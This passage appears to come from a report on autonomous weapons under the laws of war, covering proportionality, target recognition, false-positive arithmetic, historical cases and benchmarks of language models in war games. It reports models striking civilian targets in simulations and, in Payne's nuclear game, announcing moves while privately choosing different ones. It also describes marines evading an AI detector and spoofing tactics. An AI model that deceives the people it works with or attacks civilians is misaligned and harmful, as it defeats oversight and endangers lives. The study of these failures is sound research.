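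The commander still has to decide whether the harm would be excessive. Let C be the expected number of civilian deaths, A the expected number of soldiers' lives saved, and k the number of civilian deaths she would accept for each soldier saved. She may attack if C ≤ kA. If k is 1, she may use either bomb. If k is 0.5, the limit is 2.85 deaths for the large bomb and 2.1 for the small one, so she may use only the small bomb. If k is 0.2, she may use neither. The treaty doesn't specify k, and she couldn't work it out from any amount of information about the yard.

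Even this formula depends on choices that the treaty leaves open. It treats a 40% chance of ten deaths as equivalent to four certain deaths, which many people would dispute. It leaves out injuries and the loss of homes, although the rule covers both. It also measures the advantage in soldiers' lives, but the commander may care more about reopening a road that the launcher has closed.

Deciding how far to look for harm and advantage also takes some judgement. The ICRC says that an attacker must count indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if it is reasonably foreseeable. If a transformer in the yard powers a clinic, for example, the attacker must count foreseeable harm to patients from the loss of power. Britain, France, Germany and several other states assess the advantage of the attack "as a whole", not of each part separately. If this strike were one of twenty meant to destroy the enemy's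 rocket force, the commander might count a share of that larger gain towards its advantage. The ICRC accepts such reasoning for coordinated strikes, provided the attack as a whole has defined limits.

A weapon circling above the yard could perhaps count the people at the windows, but it could not see the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans and on what the enemy will do next. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow adds that the decision depends on whether there will be another chance to attack and whether the army could achieve its aim in another way. He finds it hard to imagine a computer judging these things without human-level general intelligence. He may be too pessimistic about prediction, since software can get better at it without understanding everything that people understand. But more accurate predictions would improve only the estimates of C and A. An engineer could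 write a value for k into the software, as Arkin's governor would require, but this would be a person's moral decision, made in advance for yards the engineer had never seen.

### The reasonable commander

The law sets no ratio, so lawyers often ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. A committee used this phrase in its 2000 review of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the prosecutor of the international tribunal on the Yugoslav wars. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently, and it preferred the commander's view. Two reasonable commanders may also disagree. In the example, one might set k at 0.5 and the other at 1, and a court could accept both. The standard excludes extreme choices and lets the commander choose among the rest.

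In 2003 the same tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the trial judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties. This test protects an officer who checks carefully and is still mistaken, but not one who ignores reports he has. The judges found that shelling a football crowd with many children in it would clearly have been excessive, even though a significant number of soldiers were there.

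The Galić test is awkward to apply to an autonomous weapon. Suppose the weapon's camera records children in the yard a second before the strike, but its software does not recognise them and the commander is out of contact. On a narrow reading, the footage was never available to her, so she may have acted reasonably, although her own weapon had recorded what she needed to know. A stricter court could reply that she chose a weapon that would not show her its footage, and then ask whether that choice was reasonable, which brings in the rules on precautions.

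### Checking a target and calling off the attack

Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. They must check the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must call off an attack as soon as it is clear that the target is not military or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.

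These duties can change the answer in the example even for a commander who sets k at 1. The large bomb passes the proportionality test, but on average it kills three more civilians than the small one to save 1.5 more soldiers. She may therefore have to use the small bomb. Waiting until morning, when only twelve residents are at home, might reduce the danger further, though the launcher may have moved by then. A telephone warning would get people out of the building but might alert the launcher's crew. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military needs into account, but it does not specify how much effectiveness she must give up to spare the residents.

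The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from taking precautions. The attacker may have to use a different weapon if the autonomous one acts too fast for anyone to intervene, or makes it impossible to warn civilians, and the other weapon would avoid the problem. The ICRC also says that instructions given in advance are not enough, because attackers must keep gathering information during the attack as far as they can. The choice of weapon is itself one of the precautions, and this applies to artillery too. Artillery is lawful even though nobody can call back a shell, but a gunner should still consider whether a weapon she could call back is available.

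It is also uncertain when an attack begins if the weapon searches for its target. If the attack begins only when the weapon selects something, there may be only a fraction of a second to cancel it. The ICRC considers each strike a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the duty to cancel would apply throughout the search. Sparrow argues that if launching a weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered rises with the number of possible targets, however well the weapon recognises surrender.

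### Whether a person has to make these judgements

Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a human being to reach these conclusions or only requires the attack to be lawful. The ICRC takes the first view. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but says that people, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful. Its textual evidence includes Article 57, which places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so only human beings can apply the law on their behalf.

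Other parts of the treaty support this view less. Article 48 addresses the parties to the conflict, and Article 41 does not specify who must recognise a surrender. If a weapon reliably spared everyone who surrendered, it is hard to see which of them could complain of a breach. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller compare how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with IHL, and that comparison matters most if the law is about results. Even some critics of the weapons argue from results. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), their core objection is that computers cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones because they lack human-level judgement. A reliable machine would meet that objection even if no person judged each target.

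Heller (2023) discusses human control, compassion and accountability separately. Keeping them apart is useful here because the law can hold an officer responsible for launching a weapon without requiring her to identify each target herself. The need for someone to answer for an attack is therefore weak evidence that the same person must make every judgement in it.

In *Double Elevation*, Kalpouzos (2020) argues that lawyers spend too much time asking whether new weapons are compatible with existing rules, and that in doing so they treat the law as something an algorithm could apply. He wants a law of war that makes room for emotion, imagination and the judgement of someone in the situation, and that nobody could reduce to code. The block of flats example partly supports him, because the treaty leaves k open. Somebody must therefore choose k, but this doesn't show that the choice needs emotion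 or has to be made at the scene.

According to *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), states that want a new treaty argue that the core rules date from a time when only people could make such judgements. This explains why the existing treaty does not mention machines and why its drafters had no reason to write "human" into every article. It is plausible that they took human judgement for granted, but that does not prove that they made it a legal requirement.

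The most defensible reading lies between the two positions. It requires a person to decide to attack and to have good grounds for believing that every likely strike will be lawful. The ICRC expects commanders to assess the possible strikes before activating the weapon, so even on its account the law does not always require someone to look at each target. A machine might one day determine more reliably than frightened troops whether a soldier has surrendered, which is a question with a right answer. But there is no right answer to whether one civilian death is too many for 4.2 soldiers' lives, so testers could compare a machine's answers only with people's. A person therefore has to make that judgement even if only results matter under the law.

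The compendium from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) describes scenarios that governments can use to find out where they disagree. They cover possible uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in civil wars. The compendium follows *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (Afina, 2025), which found that many disputes about how the law applies to these weapons are old disputes about the law itself, which the weapons intensify. According to UNODA, UNIDIR arranged four workshops on the scenarios for delegates during the expert group's last session in Geneva.

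Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately offer no legal conclusions, so the scenarios cannot show whether a given attack would be lawful. But they could help governments separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If two delegations accept the same estimates for a strike and reach opposite verdicts, better sensors will not resolve their disagreement. They may be using different values of k, or one may be counting the advantage of a whole campaign while the other counts only that of a single strike.

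Whoever or whatever carries them out, the main tasks require the following kinds of understanding.

| Task | What it requires someone or something to understand |
|---|---|
| Tell fighters from civilians (Articles 48 and 50) | Who lives in the area, what carrying a weapon means there, and whether doubt remains |
| Decide whether a civilian is taking part (Article 51) | What the act is for, what harm it will do and how directly |
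| Recognise surrender or incapacity (Article 41) | What a signal means in that setting, whether it is sincere, and whether a person who gives no signal can still fight |
| Estimate civilian harm (Article 51) | Who is nearby, how buildings will react to the blast, and what people will lose later |
| Estimate military advantage (Article 51) | The commander's plan and the enemy's likely response |
| Decide whether the harm is excessive (Article 51) | How much civilian lives should count against military gains |
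| Choose precautions (Article 57) | Which other weapons, times, targets and sources of information are available |
| Cancel the attack (Article 57) | Which facts made the attack lawful, and whether they have changed |

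## How well machines recognise intent and context

Many tasks required by the laws of war depend on knowing what people are doing and why. Whether machines can work this out is an empirical question, and the answer differs for three abilities that people often confuse. Detection means noticing that something is there, such as a person at the edge of a wood. Classification means putting it in a category, such as a man with a rifle. Understanding means knowing what he is doing, which might be guarding sheep or waiting in ambush. A system can be good at detection and classification but very poor at understanding.

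Mistakes can also begin before any camera is used. If an army has decided that every man with a radio counts as a fighter, better cameras will not correct that error and will help it find more people wrongly counted as fighters. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and looks for ways to reduce false positives at each stage.

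### What machines can see and what they understand

Machines do best with objects that look distinctive. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), researchers ran a standard object-detection algorithm, which picked out the markings on tents and trucks in pictures of a mobile military hospital. They treat this as a simple example, and list signs of surrender and people who are hors de combat among other things a machine might learn to recognise. They describe the whole set of problems as ranging from easy to "difficult, but not impossible".

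Classification has become much more flexible. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes software from the Draper laboratory that lets a user with no technical training define a new kind of target with a few words or pictures just before a mission. This is useful for unusual targets, but it means that perhaps nobody has measured how often the system gets that target wrong.

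Flexible classifiers can make odd mistakes. In the simulation in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), small commercial models directing drones to defend an area against intruders mistook civilian drones for hostile ones and vice versa. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one civilian drone hostile partly because it had propeller guards, which protect people from the blades. The published examples cover only a handful of pictures, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

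The evidence for machine understanding is weaker still. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that process both images and language on 8,000 questions about how things move and what people are trying to do in real-world videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly. Eleven people averaged 91% on the same questions, and the lowest score among them was 85%.

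The researchers also checked whether the models' errors came from missing visual details or misinterpreting them. For 200 of the questions, they added an easier one about something a viewer had to notice to answer the original. Six of the seven models got between 70.5% and 86% of the easier questions right, at least 32 percentage points more than on the originals. So most of the models could usually pick out the details they needed but still misread the action.

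These were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Training on the right material also helps. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model on questions about intention, its score on such questions rose by about 7 points, compared with about 4 when they trained it only on questions about motion. *IntentVLM* (2026) treats intention as a separate problem: one component proposes what a person might be trying to do, and another chooses among the proposals. The paper reports better predictions than general video models make. But its training video shows people from the viewpoint of a robot working out what they intend, and those people probably had no reason to hide it, unlike a scout with a radio.

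### Ten fighters among a thousand people

On a busy road, the loitering munition's first target was about as likely to be civilian as military, even though it rarely made mistakes. The same problem arises when a weapon searches for people. Suppose it searches a town of 10 fighters and 990 civilians, and flags 95% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians as fighters. On average, it would flag 9.5 fighters and 9.9 civilians, so about half of the people it flags would be civilians.

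More generally, suppose there are F fighters and C civilians, and the system flags a share s of the fighters and a share f of the civilians. The proportion of flagged people who are fighters is then sF / (sF + fC). The table keeps s at 95% and varies f, F and C.

| Setting | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 10 fighters, 990 civilians | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
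| Same town in smoke and dust | 3% | 9.5 | 29.7 | 76% |
| Same town, far better software | 0.05% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Front line: 990 fighters, 10 civilians | 1% | 940.5 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

For 95% of the system's flags in the town to be correct, engineers would have to cut its false alarm rate from one in 100 civilians to about one in 2,000.

An overall accuracy figure does not show any of this. The maker of the system in the first row could truthfully claim that it is right about 99% of the people in the town, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of them too. Heller cited figures of about 95% for machine vision, but one cannot tell much from them about a battlefield without also knowing which mistakes make up the other 5% and how many civilians are around.

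In practice, nobody knows how many fighters there are. A commander who believes that 50 of the 1,000 people are fighters would expect five out of six flags to be correct, when only about half are.

A second check before firing helps less if it tends to repeat the first check's mistakes. If the two checks made mistakes independently, both would flag about 9 fighters and only 0.1 civilians. But a camera that has mistaken a man's hoe for a rifle will probably do so again a second later, because it is looking at the same object. A different kind of sensor, or a person standing closer, would add more. Repeated looks can even make things worse if a single flag is enough to trigger an attack. With ten independent looks at everyone, the system would flag about 95 of the civilians at least once.

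### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units destroyed two friendly jets that the system had mistaken for enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The strikes killed Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of a British Tornado, and Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

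The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. According to an accident summary by the UK Ministry of Defence, the system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a missile, and the crew fired.

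Several things had gone wrong when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the criteria stored in the Patriot were very broad and covered missiles from around the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so it was operating in what FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode", meaning that it had a crew but was cut off from the wider network. The operators were newly trained and, according to The Register (2004), relied heavily on technology to make decisions. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

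A human crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so this was not an autonomous killing. It is still evidence about how machines classify targets, and about how little a crew can add when the machine's label is nearly all they have. The software worked as its designers had programmed it. Context, such as knowing which friendly aircraft were due back that night, would have saved the Tornado, but the battery lacked the radio link it needed to get that information. An autonomous weapon whose link the enemy has jammed would be in much the same position.

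The equipment used in 2003 is long out of date, but the same type of error still occurs. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both pilots ejected safely.

### The marines and the cardboard box

Scharre's later book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a system that was meant to detect people but failed. The system came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Engineers spent six days training the algorithm with a group of marines, then held a contest, which PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) recounts. Any marine who could touch the robot undetected would win.

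All eight got past the AI undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another walked in behind fir branches. Scharre, quoted in Business Insider, explains that developers had trained the AI to detect "humans walking", but not humans somersaulting or hiding in boxes.

A sentry who had never seen this trick would still have caught them, because he knows that boxes do not cross a traffic circle by themselves. The system had learned only what walking people look like. This is usually why trained software fails in unfamiliar conditions. It learns regularities in its examples, and when snow, smoke or a new uniform breaks them, there is no guarantee of what it will do. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a demonstration video in which software marked a tree and a person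 walking through a car park as identical targets. An article on the ICRC's blog warns of a subtler error, in which enemy fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance and the system starts to treat all such vehicles as legitimate targets.

Deliberate deception is harder to deal with than chance errors. Suppose a detector misses people in one posture out of a hundred. It will do well in ordinary tests because passers-by are rarely in that posture, but an enemy who discovers the posture will use it every time. Engineers can retrain the system on somersaults and boxes, but the marines needed only a day to find these tricks and would presumably have found others.

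The marines' trial measured only failures to detect soldiers, which are mainly a problem for the attacking army. Civilians have more to fear from a weapon that mistakes them for a target, and deception can cause that error too. An enemy who understands what a weapon is built to detect could make a civilian lorry look like a rocket launcher, either to waste the weapon or to provoke an atrocity.

### Red Lines and Grey Zones

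Large language models, which armed forces are considering as planners and advisers, can be tested without cameras by examining their choices. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, placed three models in a simulated air war to see which targets they would choose.

Each simulation had six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, and another program then summarised the results for all six. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, which serve both civilians and armies. Drinkall set the war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and ran each model ten times in each region, for a total of 90 simulations.

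He used four measures. Two count strikes per simulation, one for civilian targets and one for dual-use targets. The third is the average number of expected civilian deaths across the civilian and dual-use strikes that a model chose, and the fourth is the number expected from the worst single strike in each simulation. He estimated expected deaths for each kind of target by averaging three real attacks. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths, for example, and one on a residential city as 221.

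| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per strike, early turns | Expected deaths per strike, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA all attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and their strikes became more harmful as the war went on. LLaMA and Gemini differed significantly in the number of civilian targets they struck, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. The models hardly differed in their strikes on dual-use targets. The region had little effect on civilian strikes, though two of the models struck dual-use targets less often in the South China Sea.

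The 66.7% figure is the share of simulations in which any of the six countries attacked a civilian target even once. With six countries taking three actions a turn over 14 turns, each simulation involved up to 252 choices. Picking at random from the list of actions would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, whereas LLaMA averaged fewer than four. The models mostly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably, even though these targets were about as plainly unlawful as a target can be.

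Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the models behaved worse than officers would have in the same game.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all three of Drinkall's models, and researchers have tested some of their successors. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real battles since 1945, with the names removed. Where a legal limit applied, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within it 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop did so between 31% and 38.5% of the time. The large models' mistakes tended to be subtle, such as misjudging proportionality when several aims conflicted, while the small models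 often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

AI models marked the answers using checklists from military lawyers. The three judges were also among the models being tested, so they were partly marking their own work. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. The gap of a few points between the leading models therefore means little, but the gap between large and small models is too big to be explained by errors or bias in the marking.

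Li and colleagues also removed information or added contradictory reports. Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40% was contradictory. The models seldom became more cautious. They tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other, which would help an enemy who plants false reports.

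*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on American military law and ethics rules, and reported systematic failures, with large differences between models.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines judgement under pressure in nuclear crises more than targeting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games. Before each move, a model had to assess its opponent's intentions and predict its next action. The model then announced a move and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. The models bluffed, and wrote at length about what the other side might believe. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew.

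This is some evidence against the claim that machines cannot reason about intention at all. But the models received the situation in words, and a plausible account of an opponent's thinking may still be wrong. Their behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Testing them only without a deadline would therefore have given a badly wrong picture of how they would act with one.

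*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. The researchers asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and the models gave the same answer all five times on just 43% of the escalation questions. A commander who asked such a system twice might easily get two different recommendations.

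### What these simulations show about weapons

In Drinkall's simulation, a language model picked targets from a list in which the hospital was labelled as a hospital. A munition that searches a valley for armoured vehicles has a very different task, because it must recognise objects without labels, sometimes through smoke. Even a perfect score in the simulation would not have shown that the model could detect or classify targets. A bad score is more informative, because a model that sometimes attacks a clearly labelled refugee camp is unlikely to be safer when the label is missing.

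The results are most relevant to planning and advice, including the agents Davidovic describes, which turn a commander's broad order into specific targets. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill someone at once, whereas one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable in a decision-support system with a careful user but too high for an autonomous weapon.

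Simulations also can't show how often a model would make the same choice in a real war. The models' choices may partly reflect what people have written about imaginary crises, much of which involves escalation. Armed forces could also retrain the models or restrict their options. The studies do show that choices vary with the model, the deadline and the run, so one reassuring demonstration is not enough to assume that a model will behave the same way in the field.

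### Whether AI still lacks common sense

Critics such as Heyns listed common sense among the things that autonomous weapons lack, which was plainly true in 2013. The claim now needs restating, because today's language models can explain why someone herding goats would not need to circle a hidden sniper team.

A question that spread online in February 2026 shows that models can still miss context. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Model Says Walk* that even the right answer doesn't establish that a model understood the problem, since it may merely favour driving.

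They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small change. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the hidden difficulty that a couch is too heavy to carry. Let p₁ be how often a model allows for the difficulty when it exists, and p₂ how often it does so when it does not. The score is p₁ − p₂, so a model that always gives the cautious answer gets zero. Human volunteers scored 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6 allowed for the difficulty every time it existed, but also 18% of the time when it did not, so it scored 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, and the other nine models ranged from 0.41 to 0.84. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the volunteers largely agreed.

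Models do much worse on other tests. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and hid the impossibility among distances, prices and schedules. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go ahead only 55% of the time. But the researchers kept the questions that had fooled a model, so this figure is a poor guide to how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The models usually knew the relevant facts when asked about them without the distracting task. Some noticed the problem and carried on anyway. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged about 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. The paper likewise attributes these errors to models failing to use knowledge they already have.

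The two car-wash studies disagree about how much simple changes to the instructions help. Wu and colleagues find that such changes close much of the gap. Li and Zhang's team tried several and found that most of the improvement disappeared once they scored the questions in pairs. Their result is more convincing, because all of Wu and colleagues' requests contain a trap, so instructions that made a model treat every request as a trap would raise its score.

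The best AI models now have a great deal of common-sense knowledge, and they apply it nearly as well as people do on short, clear written questions. They are less reliable when the answer depends on an unstated fact and the question includes striking but irrelevant details. Wu and colleagues found that extra numbers made the models more likely to fail, and targeting reports contain many numbers, such as distances, speeds and confidence scores.

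### Small computers and a live enemy

These results come mostly from large models running in data centres, which a weapon cannot reach if the enemy is jamming its radio link. A model on board has to fit the weapon's own computer, so engineers often shrink it by storing its internal numbers less precisely. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this in WARBENCH by running the three small models on a gaming laptop. At the usual precision, Llama-3.2-3B stayed within the legal limits 31% of the time. At the lowest precision, 4 bits per number, this fell to 7.5%. Its score for decision quality fell proportionally less, from 0.17 to 0.10.

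The small models were also slow. At full precision, they took about half a minute to reach a decision, in which time a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres. Even the compressed versions usually missed the researchers' five-second limit.

A weapons designer would be unlikely to use a general chatbot in this way. Specialised software that only detects and classifies objects can run quickly on small hardware, and it may be adequate for recognising ships or tanks. When a weapon must also understand what people are doing, its small computer can run only the less capable systems, and the more capable ones need a link to a computer elsewhere. This may change as hardware and small models improve.

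None of these studies tested a system that runs on a weapon's own computer, watches people through a moving camera and judges their intentions while they try to fool it. Armed forces may have done such tests in secret. The public evidence covers these elements separately, and good results on each would not guarantee a good result when they are combined.

### What an adequate test would measure

An adequate test would score detection, classification and understanding separately, as Gu and colleagues did with their easier questions. If a weapon attacks a surrendering man, engineers need to know whether it failed to detect his hands or detected them but misinterpreted them, because the remedies are different.

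The test would also use pairs of scenes that differ in one important respect, because otherwise a weapon that rarely fired could appear to recognise intent and context well. The same man would cross the same field with a rifle in one scene and a hoe in the other, or a soldier would lay down his rifle in one and raise it in the other. The weapon's score would be how often it holds fire when it should, minus how often it holds fire when it need not. A weapon that always fired or never fired would score zero.

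The number of civilians in the test matters as much as the number of fighters. In the town of 1,000 people, the weapon could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 2,000 if 95% of its flags were to be correct. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, testers would need to show it about 6,000 civilians without a single false alarm. (If the true error rate were one in 2,000, the chance of no errors in n civilians would be 0.9995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 6,000.) Showing it the same 60 actors a hundred times would not be enough, because the weapon would repeat its mistakes. The testers would have to vary the weather and the civilians' age, clothing and customs, and report results separately for groups such as farmers or children, who might bear most of the errors.

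Jensen and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times and varying details that should not affect the answer. Testers could do the same with a weapon by replaying one scene from slightly different angles and checking whether the decision changes.

They would also have to test the actual weapon, using its own camera and computer, with its radio link jammed and a realistic time limit. Some scenes should be impossible to resolve, to test whether the weapon recognises this and holds fire. Soldiers should face the same scenes with the same information, because Arkin's standard requires a comparison with people, which Drinkall's study lacked.

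Finally, the test needs opponents who want to win. Eight marines with a day to experiment revealed more about the DARPA system than its six days of training had. The opponents should have weeks to practise on a copy of the weapon and a reward for every trick that works, including tricks that make it attack a civilian. A pass would then show only that this team had failed to beat this version. The testers would have to repeat the exercise with opponents after each software update and whenever the enemy in the field found a new trick.

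## Whether human judgement and empathy restrain killing

People may hold fire when a machine would not, but they also sometimes kill out of fear, anger or confusion. Keeping a person in charge of every strike protects civilians only if people hold fire often enough to make up for those killings. Writers on both sides tend to argue from a handful of famous cases. A survey of troops and some recent experiments are more systematic, but none of them measures how often people refrain from killing.

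### Petrov's five missiles

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He correctly dismissed the warning. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by WGBH (2017), says protocol required Petrov to pass it up the chain of command.

According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the alert mainly because the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. Akarinohon's *Stanislav Petrov*, a reposted encyclopedia article, lists other reasons: the system was new, the alert had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast, and ground radar had picked up nothing.

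Petrov's main reason is sound. Suppose an alarm is as likely to come from a fault as from an attack, and that one attack in 50 would begin with about five missiles, while one fault in five would show about that many. An alarm showing five missiles is then ten times as likely to be a fault as an attack. These figures are invented, and Petrov was far less confident than they suggest. In a 2015 interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he put his chances of being right at about even. His account of his reasons may have become tidier as he retold it.

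Empathy plays little part in his account. He said he had no time to think about whether he would start a world war, because he had to decide how far to trust the computer. He showed common sense about how such a war would begin. An engineer could have written a similar check into the software, for instance by requiring radar confirmation, but evidently nobody had.

Petrov also thought his colleagues would have reported an attack if they had been on duty, because they had purely military training and would have followed instructions. If he was right, it was not enough to have a human on duty; it had to be someone inclined to doubt the machine. His superiors would still have had to decide how to respond to a warning, so nobody knows whether war would have followed. But people in the same armed forces had shot down a South Korean passenger jet three weeks earlier.

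### Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, many of them women and children. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who was flying a scout helicopter, saw soldiers advancing on villagers sheltering in a bunker and landed between the two groups. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot the villagers, then persuaded other helicopter pilots to fly the villagers out. His crew also rescued a child from a ditch full of bodies. Thompson reported the killings to his superiors, which helped end them.

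Empathy probably explains more of Thompson's conduct than of Petrov's. But the soldiers on the ground were closer to the victims than Thompson was. They could see the villagers' faces and hear them plead, and most of those ordered to shoot did so, though a few refused. Heyns wanted to preserve people's chance to appeal to their killers' humanity, but that chance saved very few of the villagers.

Thompson stopped other people from killing, as well as declining to take part himself. A comparison of individual shooters would miss this kind of restraint. If machines had replaced the soldiers, someone would still have needed to watch them and have a way to stop them.

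### Marshall's soldiers who did not fire

If most people are deeply reluctant to kill, restraint would not depend on someone like Thompson being present. The American military writer S. L. A. Marshall claimed to have shown this reluctance in *Men Against Fire* (1947). He wrote that only 15 to 20% of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle, even when their own lives were in danger. He thought that a normal man has an inner resistance to killing, often without realising it, and will avoid taking life if he can.

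Marshall said his figure came from group interviews with infantry companies straight after combat. His book mentions about 400 companies, but HistoryNet notes that the number seemed to change over the years. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) cites a later claim of more than 600. By Marshall's own estimate of how long an interview took, the interviews would have continued well into the postwar years, but he was not still conducting them then.

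The historian Roger Spiller found no support for the figure in Marshall's papers. He wrote that the collection of data "appears to have been an invention", as quoted by History News Network. The aide who accompanied Marshall in Europe could not remember him asking soldiers about it. Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, also found that Marshall had hinted that he had commanded infantry in combat, though his service record shows no such command. This matters more because Marshall left no interview notes for others to check.

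Engen also asks what the figure would mean if it were true. Marshall seldom stayed with a company for more than a few days, so at best he learned what each man did in one action, and could not tell whether the same four-fifths held their fire every time. If a random fifth of the men fired in each action, 89% of the men would have fired at least once after ten actions.

A soldier may also hold fire because he can't see a target, he is terrified, firing would reveal his position, or an officer has told him to wait. Canadian soldiers fought the same enemy in the same places as the Americans, and their army trained them to save their fire. Engen found that Canadian officers who commented on infantry fire in wartime questionnaires typically complained that there was too much of it, and none complained of too little. He did find some American reports of men not firing, but these reports do not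 support Marshall's figure or his explanation.

Even believers in Marshall's theory have little reason to rely on this reluctance to shoot. Dave Grossman, a retired officer who built on Marshall's work, claims that the right training can get almost every soldier to shoot. If so, an army can remove the restraint if it chooses. A general reluctance would also protect enemy soldiers as much as civilians, so it would not show that people are good at judging whom to spare.

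### What troops in Iraq admitted

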